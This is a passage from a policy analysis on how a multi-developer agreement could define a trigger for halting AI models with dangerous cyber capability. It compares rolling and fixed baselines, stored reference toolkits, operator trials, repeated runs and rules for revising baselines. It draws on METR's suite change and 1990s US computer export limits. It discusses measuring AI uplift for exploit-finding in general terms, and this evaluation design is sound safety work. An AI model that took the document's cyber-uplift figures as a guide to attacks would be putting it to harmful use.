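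Anthropic writes in the same policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". The rewrite shows how hard it is for a single company to commit in advance to an absolute standard. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a unilateral pause, since nobody had tried one on those terms.

### What a halt would prevent

A halt is expensive, and its benefit is the harm it prevents. Supporters of a rolling baseline can argue that only today's tools are relevant to that benefit. If attackers can already solve 80 programs with public products, stopping D, which solves 95, denies them at most 15 more. D leads the conventional tools by 75 programs, but a halt would not stop attackers from solving 60 of those, because public products already solve them.

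This reasoning is right about past releases, but a rolling baseline also treats future releases as inevitable, when a coordinated halt is meant to stop them. How much a halt prevents depends on who takes part. The next table shows how many programs attackers could solve if a halt began when developers tested B, before its release. It assumes that conventional tools don't improve and that public tools already contain A.

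| Who stops | When B would have reached the tools | When C would have | When D would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Only B's developer, with equally advanced rivals | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Every developer except outsiders one generation behind | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Every developer | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If only B's developer stops, the halt prevents almost nothing, because attackers get the same abilities from its rivals. If every developer stops, the halt prevents 20 programs at first, then 40, then 55. B's gain of 20 over the rolling baseline correctly measures the effect of withholding B for one generation, but it leaves out 35 of the 55 programs that a lasting halt by every developer would eventually prevent.

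In the intermediate case, developers outside the agreement are one generation behind, and the halt keeps attackers 20, 20 and then 15 programs below where they would have been, the same figures as the rolling gains of B, C and D. A rolling baseline therefore gives a fair estimate of a halt's benefit if capable outsiders follow closely, but underestimates it if they are far behind or have joined the agreement.

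A delay of one generation may still be worthwhile. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief advantage now and should find and fix weaknesses before offensive abilities spread. A halt could prolong that advantage, but it could also keep a better analyzer from defenders. Its net value therefore depends on whether trusted defenders can use the halted model.

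The rolling argument is also circular when every party uses it. Suppose three equally advanced developers each reason that stopping would achieve nothing because the other two would continue. All three then continue, and each prediction turns out to be correct. An agreement can prevent this by making each party's restraint depend on the others'. Anthropic already has commitments of this kind, under which it aims to follow its recommendations for the whole industry where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI also favours "collective action among frontier labs" and government measures that make monitoring and coordination easier.

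Neither company has shown that such coordination would hold. Outsiders may catch up, a member may cheat, and models the public can already download will remain in use. These are good reasons to estimate what a halt would achieve before agreeing to one, but weaker reasons to put a rolling baseline in the trigger, since that would build in the assumption that coordination fails even when the parties have arranged it.

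### Which baseline to write into the trigger

The case is stronger for using the fixed conventional baseline in the condition that fires the trigger. Its score doesn't rise when a vendor releases a product, and testers can run the same tools again on a new test set. Measuring against it also shows the combined effect of many small steps, which is the main thing a rolling baseline fails to show.

The parties should still test each model against current public tools and publish the result as a separate figure. In the example, they would use B's lead of 40 to decide whether the trigger fires and its gain of 20 to judge what withholding B would achieve. In a related rule, Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks in its risk reports even where its own marginal contribution is limited. But if the gain over current tools can cancel a halt, the trigger has a rolling baseline,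 regardless of how its text describes the first figure.

A fixed conventional baseline has a serious drawback for parties that start late. If public tools with AI already solve 60 programs on the day of signature, models on the market have already exceeded the firing score of 45. The parties would have to halt immediately, and few developers would sign on those terms. The parties could instead fix a baseline with AI at the date of signature, which would raise the firing score to 85. They would then be accepting the existing risk and limiting only any increase. Reducing the margin to 15 would recover some of the protection, because the trigger would fire at 75, and C would fire it instead of D.

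The reference date also affects how much sorting the testers have to do. The first language-model features in the fuzzers and scanners described earlier appeared in 2023. A baseline of tools from the end of 2022 would contain hardly any embedded models, so testers would have few components to switch off and few model-written files to argue about. They would have to examine almost every product if the date were in 2026.

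An early date also has a drawback, because old tools can do badly for reasons unrelated to their capability. A scanner with a 2022 database can't recognise a flaw published in 2025, but the same scanner could find it in seconds with a current database. On a test set full of recent, published flaws, a new model would appear to have a large lead over the scanner, but much of that lead would be due to the outdated database. The problem is smaller on a test of zero-days, where a newer database wouldn't help.

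## Turning the reference point into a repeatable test

To apply a fixed baseline, the parties to an agreement need a reference toolkit, which is a listed, versioned and stored set of tools from the reference date. Writing the date into the agreement doesn't give anyone a way to rerun those tools. Testers build the toolkit once and run it beside each new model. On the same targets, it should produce about the same baseline score every time.

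### Listing and storing the tools

The list should cover the tools a capable attacker would have used on the reference date, including exploitation tools if the trigger counts exploits. Because the list determines the baseline score, the parties should agree on how to choose the tools before anyone sees a result.

A drafter who copies a list of tools from the research literature may put a language model into a conventional baseline. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), for example, names CodeQL, Bandit, Infer and LlamaFirewall as widely adopted static analysis tools. The first three are conventional analyzers, but LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in 2025 to protect AI agents, contains language models as well as a code scanner.

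Each entry in the toolkit list needs the tool's version, its settings and the files it depends on, such as an analyzer's rules, a scanner's templates or a fuzzer's harnesses and starting inputs. To check for gaps, testers can ask outside experts to propose other tools that existed on the reference date. If one of those tools solves programs that the toolkit misses, the list is incomplete.

A complete virtual machine is safer to store than a folder of installers because it also preserves the operating system, compiler and libraries. Commercial tools need a licence that won't expire and doesn't depend on the vendor's server. Testers should also store a small calibration set of target programs with the toolkit and record its score on them. If the toolkit solved 12 of 15 calibration programs on the reference date and solves only 8 three years later, something in the stored copy has broken, and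 testers have to repair it before they score any model.

### Confirming that the AI is off

After turning off a tool's AI functions in its settings, testers should try to use one of those functions and confirm that it fails. Cutting the machine off from the network blocks remote models but not local ones, so testers also have to search the stored copy for model files and watch for unexplained load on the graphics processor.

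Cutting the network connection can also break conventional functions, such as looking up published flaws in an online database. Testers can run the toolkit once with a monitored connection and once without a connection. If the score drops in the second run, the traffic log from the first should show whether the tool lost a language model or just a database. If it lost only a database, testers can add a stored copy.

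### Operators, time and money

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticise company thresholds for not specifying whether a novice or an expert is using the model. The user's skill can decide the test result. A novice may get nothing out of AFL++ or Metasploit, so all of the capability appears to come from the model. An expert gets a lot out of the same tools, which reduces the model's advantage over them. The trigger should therefore specify the attacker's skill level.

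A script can replace the operator for tools that run unattended, and it does the same thing every time. It can't study a crash and work out how to exploit it, so tests of exploitation usually need people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) warns that varied participants require a much larger sample, and recommends recording each person's background. No operator should attack the same program both with and without the model, because the second attempt benefits from the first. Randomly assigning people to programs and conditions avoids this. If scores differ more between operators than between conditions, the group is too small or too mixed.

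Both runs should cost the same in total. Suppose testers have $1,000 for each. They spend it all on processors in the baseline run, and $600 on processors and $400 on the model in the other. If they instead spend $1,000 on processors in both runs and add $400 for the model, part of the model's apparent lead may come from the extra money.

If the toolkit is still finding flaws at a steady rate when its time budget runs out, the run was too short and the baseline is too low. Models also benefit from larger budgets. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on a simulated company network in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. Testers should therefore report results at two or three budgets, because a score means little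 without its budget.

### Choosing the targets

The mix of flaws in the test set can decide whether the trigger fires. According to *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026), fuzzers still struggle with logic bugs, which usually don't cause a crash. Suppose the conventional tools solve 35 percent of programs with memory flaws and 5 percent of programs with logic flaws, while an operator with the tools and a new model solves 55 percent of both. The gain is then 20 percentage points for memory flaws and 50 for logic flaws.

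| Test set of 100 programs | Tools alone | Tools and model | Lead | Fires at a margin of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 memory flaws, 10 logic flaws | 32 | 55 | 23 | No |
| 50 of each | 20 | 55 | 35 | Yes |
| 10 memory flaws, 90 logic flaws | 8 | 55 | 47 | Yes |

The parties should set the mix of flaws in advance, ideally to match those that attackers exploit in practice, and report a separate score for each kind.

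Testers also have to choose between known flaws and zero-days. They can count how many known flaws each run missed, but a model's training data may include descriptions of those flaws. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models may solve some public hacking challenges only because they have seen the published solutions. Nobody knows how many zero-days there are to find, so testers can't count what a run missed. Testers can avoid both problems by planting new flaws in private programs, but planted flaws may be easier or more artificial than real ones.

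### Choosing what to count

Distinct flaws are the easiest outcome to measure once testers have grouped crashes by cause. The most reliable way to group them is to fix a flaw and see which crashes disappear. Working exploits are closer to harm, but conventional tools produce so few that the baseline may be near zero, and the trigger would then depend almost entirely on the model's own score.

A few companies have defined their thresholds in terms of cost or time. Jackson and colleagues quote the developer Magic, whose policy refers to a tenfold reduction in what it costs a malicious expert to discover zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Meta refers to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework suggested a twofold saving of operators' time, but OpenAI later removed that figure. Each of these figures needs a measured baseline, because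 nobody can confirm a tenfold saving without knowing the original cost.

Counts and costs can lead to opposite conclusions. If a model lets attackers solve the same 20 programs for a tenth of the price, it adds no programs but meets a tenfold cost threshold. If it solves 30 programs that the tools can't solve at any price, there is no earlier cost to compare with. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that success rates on complete attacks hide progress on the steps that used to require rare specialists. Irregular sells evaluations of AI models, but its argument is sound when a human attacker directs the operation and needs help with only one hard step.

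Working exploits seem the best main outcome for a halt trigger, because they show an ability attackers can use. Testers should also publish the cost per exploit and the results for individual steps. If the parties also want to halt when attacks become cheaper, they need a second condition with its own margin.

### Repeating the runs

Fuzzing researchers learned the value of repeated runs from flawed experiments. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every one. Both fuzzers and language models make random choices, so a single run of either can be lucky.

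Suppose the toolkit solves 17, 20 and 23 programs in three runs, and the toolkit plus a new model solves 41, 46 and 51. The averages are 20 and 46, so the lead is 26, one more than the margin of 25. But the standard error of that lead, the usual measure of its uncertainty, is about 3.4 programs, so the true lead could easily be 22 or 30. With ten runs of each and the same spread, the standard error would fall to about 1.8.

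More runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of programs. If the 100 programs are a random sample from a much larger group, a lead of 26 has a standard error of about 4.4 for that reason alone, and only a larger test set would reduce it. The trigger should state the number of runs and programs and how to treat a result close to the margin. Testers should also avoid pooling runs, as the researchers did when they tested plain fuzzing on the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws. Pooling counts every flaw found in any run, which gives a higher score than a typical run and hides the spread.

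### Tools and agents on the same targets

Published comparisons rarely meet all these conditions. Google's comparison of a fuzzer and an agent on V8 covered six months but left out costs. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the teams' systems had far more time than plain fuzzing had in the later test.

*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a newer system in which language models pick out suspicious places in the code and a fuzzer helps to test them. It detected 36 of 40 vulnerabilities in a benchmark from the challenge's final. Those 40 appear to be the same C flaws of which plain fuzzing found 30. If so, the system beat plain fuzzing by 6 flaws, or 15 percentage points, although the two tests may have used different hardware, time limits and starting inputs. Even a perfect system could have led by only 10 flaws, or 25 points, so this benchmark leaves little room to measure how much a strong model adds.

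The same system also found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects that OSS-Fuzz covers, and the projects' maintainers had confirmed 26 of them. Those projects had already been fuzzed for years, so the result does not clearly show that the system is better than conventional fuzzing. As with the scans of curl, the order in which the tools ran affects the result. *Agentic Fuzzing* reports that its agent, AFuzz, found more bugs in V8 after Big Sleep had already found some there. This shows that Big Sleep had missed some bugs, but not which agent is better. A fair test starts both tools on the same unpatched copy and withholds each one's findings from the other until both have finished.

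### What the comparison group could use

Trials with human operators measure uplift most directly, but there are few in cybersecurity. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one novice using an AI agent framework with the 29 people who had entered a hacking competition the year before. The novice worked on a rebuilt version of the challenges. With one novice and no random assignment, the study can't separate the effect of the software from that of the person using it.

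Trials in biology are better documented. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial in which researchers randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Participants worked on laptops supplied by the researchers, who blocked email and messaging and recorded searches and chats. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such trials, reports that this one had 153 participants and found no significant result.

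In the same comparison, a trial with 57 novices had a very different result. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that this trial used computer-based tasks and compared novices with AI, novices without it, models alone and human experts, which is close to the four-way test described earlier. The two trials used models of roughly the same generation, so the type of task probably explains much of the difference. Hacking is also computer work, but that is only weak evidence that a cyber trial would find a similar gain.

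Keeping AI away from the comparison group is difficult. In the laboratory trial, all participants received four hours of training with language models before being randomly assigned to groups. This kept the groups alike, but it taught the internet-only group to use tools they could open at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting biological and chemical evaluations, warns about such after-hours use. It adds that search engines increasingly contain AI, and that some researchers restrict the comparison group to "2023 level online resources". A cyber trial could give its comparison group the reference toolkit and a stored copy of the toolkit's documentation, without live search.

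### How a stored baseline decays

Even a well-stored toolkit becomes less reliable over time, and the errors don't all push the result the same way.

| What changes | Likely error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor updates or closes an online service | The baseline changes or disappears | Leave the service out of the toolkit |
| Old tools meet new compilers, file formats and languages | The baseline is too low | Build targets with software from the reference date |
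| Developers patch public targets and publish the details, which enter training data | The new model's score is too high | Use private targets |
| Operators get used to working with AI | The baseline is usually too low | Train operators on the toolkit and check them on the calibration set |

Choosing test targets that suit old tools conflicts with keeping those targets out of new models' training data. Targets from the reference date work well with the old tools, but the training data of new models probably includes descriptions of their flaws. Recent targets are less likely to be in the training data, but an old analyzer may fail on them because it can't parse the latest version of a programming language. Testers can avoid both problems by writing new private programs with the languages and compilers of the reference date. This is expensive, and after a decade such programs may no longer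 resemble the software that attackers face.

Testers can also check for memorised answers by comparing a model's scores on flaws published before and after its training cutoff. If the two groups are equally difficult, a large drop on the later flaws suggests that the model memorised some of the earlier ones.

Operators' skills are harder to preserve than software. Someone who has let a model write harnesses for three years may have become slow at writing them by hand, which would lower the toolkit's score and make the new model seem to add more than it does. Testers can save and replay the original operators' commands and scripts, but only on the original targets. For new targets, they have to recruit operators, retrain them and confirm that they match the original scores on the calibration set.

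### SaferAI's risk model

A drafter could avoid storing tools by estimating harm instead. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do this for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, the expected harm per year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

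If 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5 percent of the attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 12 and the success rate to 8 percent, the expected harm rises to about $23 million. The stored toolkit could reveal only part of this change, because it doesn't measure how many people decide to attack.

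SaferAI's baseline describes a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. Murray and colleagues assume that any AI the attackers have couldn't solve the easiest benchmark task used in their estimates. They support this by noting that most of their incident data covers roughly the previous two to three years, before attackers widely adopted AI. They also note that GPT-4o solved only 12.5 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in May 2024. Because GPT-4o did solve some tasks, the assumption holds only if the few tasks they selected for their estimates were harder than those.

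The age of the data keeps most AI-assisted attacks out of the baseline, but updating the model in 2028 with the previous three years of incidents would bring them in without any change to the baseline's definition. A drafter who borrows this approach should use a fixed range of years for the data. The data also has gaps that no update would fill, because attackers don't report their failures and victims often keep quiet.

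To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model able to solve a given benchmark task. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part, and they covered only one of the nine kinds of attack. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts. They used both methods for the attack the human experts covered, and the humans' estimates of the increase in harm were much larger, sometimes more than ten times as large. If a halt depended on such an estimate, the choice of estimators could determine whether it was triggered.

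Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. But unlike a toolkit, their approach covers attacks that nobody could test in a realistic trial, such as espionage by a major state, and it can estimate the effect of models that don't exist yet. It is therefore better suited to helping the parties choose a margin than to deciding whether a model has exceeded it.

### Thresholds stated as probabilities

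Jackson and colleagues also object to treating a threshold as a strict yes-or-no point. They propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that give a probability for each possible state of each factor and use arrows to show which factors influence others. When new evidence arrives about one factor, the network recalculates the probabilities for the rest. A trigger could then fire once the probability of an unacceptable level of risk passes an agreed figure.

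Suppose the parties initially put a 20 percent probability on a model being able to break into well-protected networks. The model then completes a simulated attack. They believe a truly capable model would do this 80 percent of the time and a less capable one 30 percent of the time. The probability rises to

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.4

This result fires a trigger set at 30 percent but not one set at 50 percent. If the parties had started at 50 percent instead of 20, the same test would have raised the probability to about 73 percent, and both triggers would have fired. The parties have to state their assumptions to use this method, but they could argue over the starting figure as easily as over a baseline.

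Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such networks need regular updates to both their structure and their numbers, that data on AI-assisted attacks is scarce, and that statistics can't determine how much risk society should accept. A simpler version works with the toolkit. In the example with three runs and a lead of 26, there is a roughly 60 percent probability that the true lead reaches the margin of 25. The parties could agree in advance that any probability above, say, 50 percent fires the trigger.

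### A fixed task instead of a toolkit

Anterola and colleagues propose a test that needs no comparison with conventional tools. A model reaches their lowest threshold if it completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network at least some of the time, with a budget of 100 million tokens and with the surrounding software and number of attempts fixed in advance. Reaching the threshold triggers stronger safeguards, not a halt. They chose this threshold because no model released before 2026 had completed the attack, so the implicit baseline is the failure of earlier models.

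The test is easy to explain, and every developer can take the same one. Nobody has to preserve a 2022 scanner or find operators who can work without AI. The condition also can't change when vendors add language models to their products, as long as the simulated network and the rules stay the same.

The statistical rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval, the range of success rates compatible with the results, to be above zero. With the method Anterola and colleagues specify, a single success always meets this requirement, so the rule doesn't protect against a lucky run. For example, one success in ten attempts gives an interval from about 0.3 to 45 percent.

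Unlucky runs matter more. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time has about an 11 percent chance of failing every attempt if testers allow ten, and about a 51 percent chance if they allow only three. Anterola and colleagues list models with no success in ten attempts as having a success rate below 5 percent, but ten failures are compatible with a rate of up to 31 percent. Chance alone could explain why one model they report on completed 3 of 10 attempts in an April 2026 evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one.

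A simulated network also becomes less useful over time. Models may learn its layout if details become public, and once several models complete it every time, its results no longer distinguish between them. The Frontier Model Forum adds that such simulations may lack active defenders, so a model that succeeds in one may still fail against a real company.

Without a comparison, a completed attack shows what the model can do but not how much it adds to what attackers could already do. Testers could measure this by having a skilled operator attack the same network with the reference toolkit and the same amount of time and money. If the operator never succeeds, the model has given attackers something new. If the operator succeeds in four attempts out of ten, the model may mainly be saving attackers the cost of a specialist.

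## Revising the baseline without letting it drift

The parties to an agreement will eventually have to revise a fixed baseline. The Shadow Brokers published stolen attack tools in 2017, and a similar leak could give everyone a technique that the reference toolkit lacks. Testers may discover that the toolkit left out an important program, or new models may solve almost the whole test set. If the baseline can't change, the trigger will eventually compare new models with conditions that no longer exist, and few governments would enforce a halt on that basis. But each increase in the baseline makes a halt less likely, so a developer whose next model is close to the score that triggers a halt has a strong incentive to ask for an increase.

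### Rules for raising the baseline

The simplest rule is that the baseline changes only through a recorded decision. The record should state what changed, what evidence supports the change, how the toolkit scored before and after, and who voted for it. This rule prevents baseline drift, defined as a rise that nobody decided on, but the parties can still approve several increases that each look modest and add up to a large one. In the invented test set, three approved increases of 10 programs each would raise the baseline from 20 to 50 and the firing score from 45 to 75.

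On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework in the same post that discussed evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. The post describes additional safeguards and doesn't propose a higher threshold, so there is no sign that OpenAI wanted to exempt Astra. But another developer in that position might want to raise the threshold to avoid halting its model. A revised baseline should therefore apply only to models whose training starts after the decision to revise it, even if a model already in training is then held to a baseline that everyone agrees is out of date.

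Testers can show how far the baseline has risen by reporting each model's lead over both the first baseline and the current one. After the three increases above, a model that solves 70 programs leads the current baseline by 20 and the first by 50. Reporting both takes one more run of the stored toolkit. This gives critics a figure to cite, but only the lead over the current baseline decides whether the trigger fires.

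A cap can. The parties agree at the start that the baseline may never rise more than *c* above its first value *B*₀, so the trigger fires at the latest when

*M* ≥ *B*₀ + *c* + *m*

With a cap of 15, the threshold can rise no higher than 20 + 15 + 25 = 60 programs. A cap makes sense if the parties think that attackers who can solve 60 programs are too dangerous, however they gained that ability. It works badly after a large leak. Suppose stolen tools take attackers from 20 programs to 50. The baseline can rise only to 35, so a model that then takes them to 62 fires the trigger even though it adds only 12.

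The parties can also exclude gains that come from models the agreement covers. Otherwise, once vendors built a covered developer's model into their tools, the baseline would rise, and the developer's next model could be more capable without triggering a halt. This rule matters much more for a baseline that includes AI than for a purely conventional one. Testers using a conventional baseline switch off embedded models anyway, so the rule mainly affects files that models have written, such as harnesses, which could enter the baseline whenever the parties move the reference date.

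The origin of a gain is hard to prove. An outside company may have trained its model on a covered model's outputs, and a harness doesn't show who wrote it. Whoever wants to raise the baseline should have to prove where the gain came from, and gains of unknown origin should not count toward it.

Suppose leaked tools first let attackers solve 28 programs. Vendors then adopt model A, from a covered developer, and attackers can solve 45. Finally, an outside company releases a model that lets them solve 70 without using A. The table gives the firing score after each event for a baseline with AI, if the parties approve every increase their rules allow.

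| Rules | After the leak | After vendors adopt A | After the outside release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded decision only | 53 | 70 | 95 |
| No credit for covered models | 53 | 53 | 95 |
| Cap of 15 | 53 | 60 | 60 |
| Cap of 15 and no credit for covered models | 53 | 53 | 60 |

Excluding covered models does not protect against the outsider. The cap does, but on its own it lets covered developers use up the whole allowance before any outsider arrives. The two rules work better together. Both still allow the 8 programs from the leak, which is the kind of change revisions are meant for.

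### METR's change of test suite

A new test set can change the result as much as a new baseline. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026, METR updated 53 tasks in its suite, removed 15 and added 73, which took the total from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). It also changed the software that runs the tests.

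METR then remeasured 14 of its 33 earlier models, so those models have results under both versions. These are five of the results, in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

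Claude Opus 4.5's result rose from 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite to 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one, although the model was the same. A trigger with an absolute threshold of five hours would have fired only on the new suite.

The 11 percent rise could easily be chance, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old suite and from 170 to 729 on the new. The pattern across models is more informative. Scores fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A single conversion factor therefore wouldn't work, and a trigger needs an overlap between suites that includes several models scoring near the firing point.

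METR also tested the new software separately. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new, so the software doesn't explain the rise to 320. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes to 164 in the same comparison, again with wide uncertainty. METR attributes only a small share of the overall changes to the software, a conclusion it needed the separate runs to reach. In March, METR (2026) examined how the assumptions in its statistical model affect the same results. A halt agreement would have to hold those assumptions constant as well, or measure the effect of changing them.

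METR could not repeat every old measurement, partly because some models were no longer publicly available. Parties to an agreement can avoid this problem by storing a few open-weight models with the toolkit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still lists the old series next to the new one, but the old one ends with models from November 2025. Testers for a trigger would have to keep running the original toolkit on each new test set, because the cap and the original baseline depend on the toolkit's score.

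The parties also have to use the overlap to convert the margin. Suppose they replace the 100 programs with 100 harder ones. On the old set, the toolkit solves 20 programs and three stored models lead it by 20, 40 and 60. On the new set, the toolkit solves 5 and the same models lead it by 10, 25 and 45. The old margin of 25 lies a quarter of the way from the first model's lead to the second's, so the equivalent margin on the new set is about 14. If the parties keep 25, the trigger won't fire until a model is good enough to have led by 40 on the old set, which makes it much less sensitive even though the baseline hasn't risen.

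### Tests that get harder as models pass them

Critics complain that AI companies already do something similar with tests for dangerous capabilities. Each time a model passes a test, someone says it was too easy to prove anything, and evaluators move on to a harder one. When a model answers biology questions as well as experts do, evaluators write questions that a web search can't answer, then test laboratory troubleshooting, and then run trials with novices.

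The explanation that a test was too easy to prove danger is often correct. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but one that passes may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. However, nobody said beforehand what would count as proof, so evaluators can answer every pass with a harder test. By the time a model is dangerous, they may have no test that convinces the people who would have to stop it.

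One proposed remedy is to work backwards from a test so demanding that passing it would justify very burdensome measures. Evaluators agree on this test first and build it before any model can pass it. The drafter of a cyber trigger could write the test and its margin into the agreement, and use easier tests only to decide when to run it. The parties could still replace the main test if its answers leaked or most models solved it, but only after running the old and new tests on the same models and comparing the results.

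### Clauses that follow competitors

Company policies contain a different kind of revision clause, which lets a developer relax its own safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. Before OpenAI uses its clause, described in the first section, it must "rigorously" confirm that the other developer's safeguards fall short, and it must share information to show that its own remain more protective.

Competitors can influence OpenAI's decisions even without this clause. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", based partly on public evidence about other developers' safeguards.

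The clause might also shorten a halt, because a lower standard for safeguards would be easier to meet. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), found similar provisions at at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. They include the comparisons by Meta, Microsoft and Amazon described earlier. Google DeepMind said it might lower its recommended security if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

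These exceptions became broader over time. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed one only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments, and the company widened it in October 2024. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind contained no such exception. The commitments weakened even though each change was a decision recorded in a published document.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave much of a reason. Anthropic argued that it would add little risk if another developer had already created the danger. OpenAI argued that its own safeguards could achieve less in that situation. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also worry about costs and delays that competitors avoid, although this reason doesn't appear in any of the frameworks.

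They accept that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, but doubt that a company can do it for a competitor's model. The company would have to establish that the competitor's model has passed the threshold and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not raise total risk. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not yet tell whether the model required them. Judging a competitor's model is harder, and many safeguards are invisible from outside.

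Total risk from misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The last condition looks especially doubtful in cybersecurity, given XBOW's results from combining models.

Williams and colleagues also object that these clauses could erode standards through "risk creep" even if every assessment were accurate. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had more fatal accidents. European transport regulation uses a comparative standard, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, whereas a competitor clause compares a developer with the least careful company.

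The brief gives no example of a company lowering its safeguards under such a clause, so the erosion it predicts is plausible but undemonstrated. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow the erosion but not prevent it, because a company could keep that promise while dropping from very strong safeguards to ones only slightly better than the other developer's. In a halt agreement, a competitor's release could be grounds for proposing a revision within the cap, but no party should be able to approve its own revision.

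OpenAI's newer proposal for industry-wide limits, in *People must remain in control of the future*, also says the limits can change with human capabilities and with confidence in safety techniques. The post sets no cap or revision procedure. It also doesn't specify whether "human capabilities" includes what people can do with AI. If the term does, each model could raise the limit for its successor.

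### US export limits on high-performance computers

In the 1990s, commercial progress also kept overtaking the threshold in American export controls on computers. Exporters needed a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as China, India and Russia, partly because the machines could help design nuclear weapons. Officials calculated each computer's rating from its design, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

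From January 1996, the rules sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier contained 50 countries, including China, India, Russia and Israel. Its limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones until August 2000, when a single limit replaced both. The table shows the limit for military buyers.

| Announced | Highest rating without a licence (MTOPS) | Main official reason |
|---|---|---|
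| January 1996 | 2,000 | Computers were available worldwide and too hard to control |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | Computers were "widely available" and "uncontrollable" |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | Rapid change in the computer industry |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Better commercial technology |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Buyers could connect many small computers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Large servers would soon be on sale everywhere |

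Each increase after 1996 roughly doubled or tripled the limit, and together they raised it by a factor of 95 in six years. The limit for civilian buyers started higher, at 7,000, so it rose by a factor of 27. Processor performance doubling every 18 months, a popular rule of thumb at the time, would have given a factor of 16.

Under a law of November 1997, the President had to send Congress a report justifying each increase, according to a 1999 account by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The report had to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. A related law required GAO to assess each proposed change. A waiting period also meant that the increase of August 2000 did not take full effect until the following fiscal year, according to *High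 Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter in a Commerce Department report.

GAO's auditors repeatedly criticised the justifications. *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 decision relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its main conclusion, that the computers were uncontrollable. GAO testimony, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), added that the government had relaxed the rules before it identified what countries of concern could do with the machines. GAO also found that subsidiaries of American manufacturers dominated the overseas market. Those subsidiaries had to follow US rules, so much of the "foreign" supply was under American control. A halt agreement would make the same mistake if it raised its baseline because of models from developers it already covered.

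GAO could not assess the 1999 increase because neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the January 2001 increase inadequately justified and called for a comprehensive study. Government agencies had declined its earlier recommendations, saying they were already reviewing similar issues, but they produced no documents when the auditors asked. A year later the limit more than doubled again. GAO found that the official justification, which focused on availability, still did not fully meet the law's requirements.

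According to *GAO*, an IT World Canada press report on that last increase, the government expected servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. The GAO objected that the case for the increase relied too heavily on industry evidence. Itanium servers later sold far below the industry's forecasts, which is a good reason to base revisions on products that testers can already buy.

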